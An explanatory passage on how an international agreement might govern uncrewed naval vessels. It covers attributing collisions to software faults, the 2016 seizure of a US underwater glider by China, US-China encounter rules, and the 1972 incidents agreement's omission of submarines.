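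Sharing explanations would be harder. If a Chinese uncrewed boat rammed an American frigate and Beijing blamed a software fault, Washington could not tell whether this was true, and a government that expected its excuses to be believed might take more risks. The agreement could reduce this problem by holding the state responsible either way and requiring it to withdraw that model of boat until it had shown a repair. Turkey's refusal in Geneva to promise to share source code or training data suggests that states would resist revealing much more than the repair.

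Uncrewed vessels have already caused disputes. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater glider that was collecting ocean data near the Philippines, and returned it five days later. The glider had no crew to object or explain what it was doing. A crew might have resisted and made the incident worse, but an uncrewed vessel is more tempting to seize because nobody gets hurt. An agreement would have to specify whether uncrewed vessels have the same protection from seizure as warships.

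The United States and China agreed in 2014 on rules for encounters between their warships, and later added rules for aircraft, but they still accuse each other of unsafe behaviour. This is partly because they disagree about where foreign forces may operate. The United States considers patrols near China's coast lawful, while China considers many of them provocations and may not want to make them safer. The Soviet navy had a stronger reason to cooperate because it also sailed near American coasts and fleets.

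The 1972 agreement also did not cover submerged submarines. American and Russian submarines kept following one another and collided in 1992 and again in 1993. An agreement on autonomous systems that began with surface vessels and aircraft would be easier to enforce, because both sides could see what happened. But it would leave out the underwater vehicles that might one day follow nuclear-armed submarines, and a nuclear power would have most reason to fear that kind of encounter.
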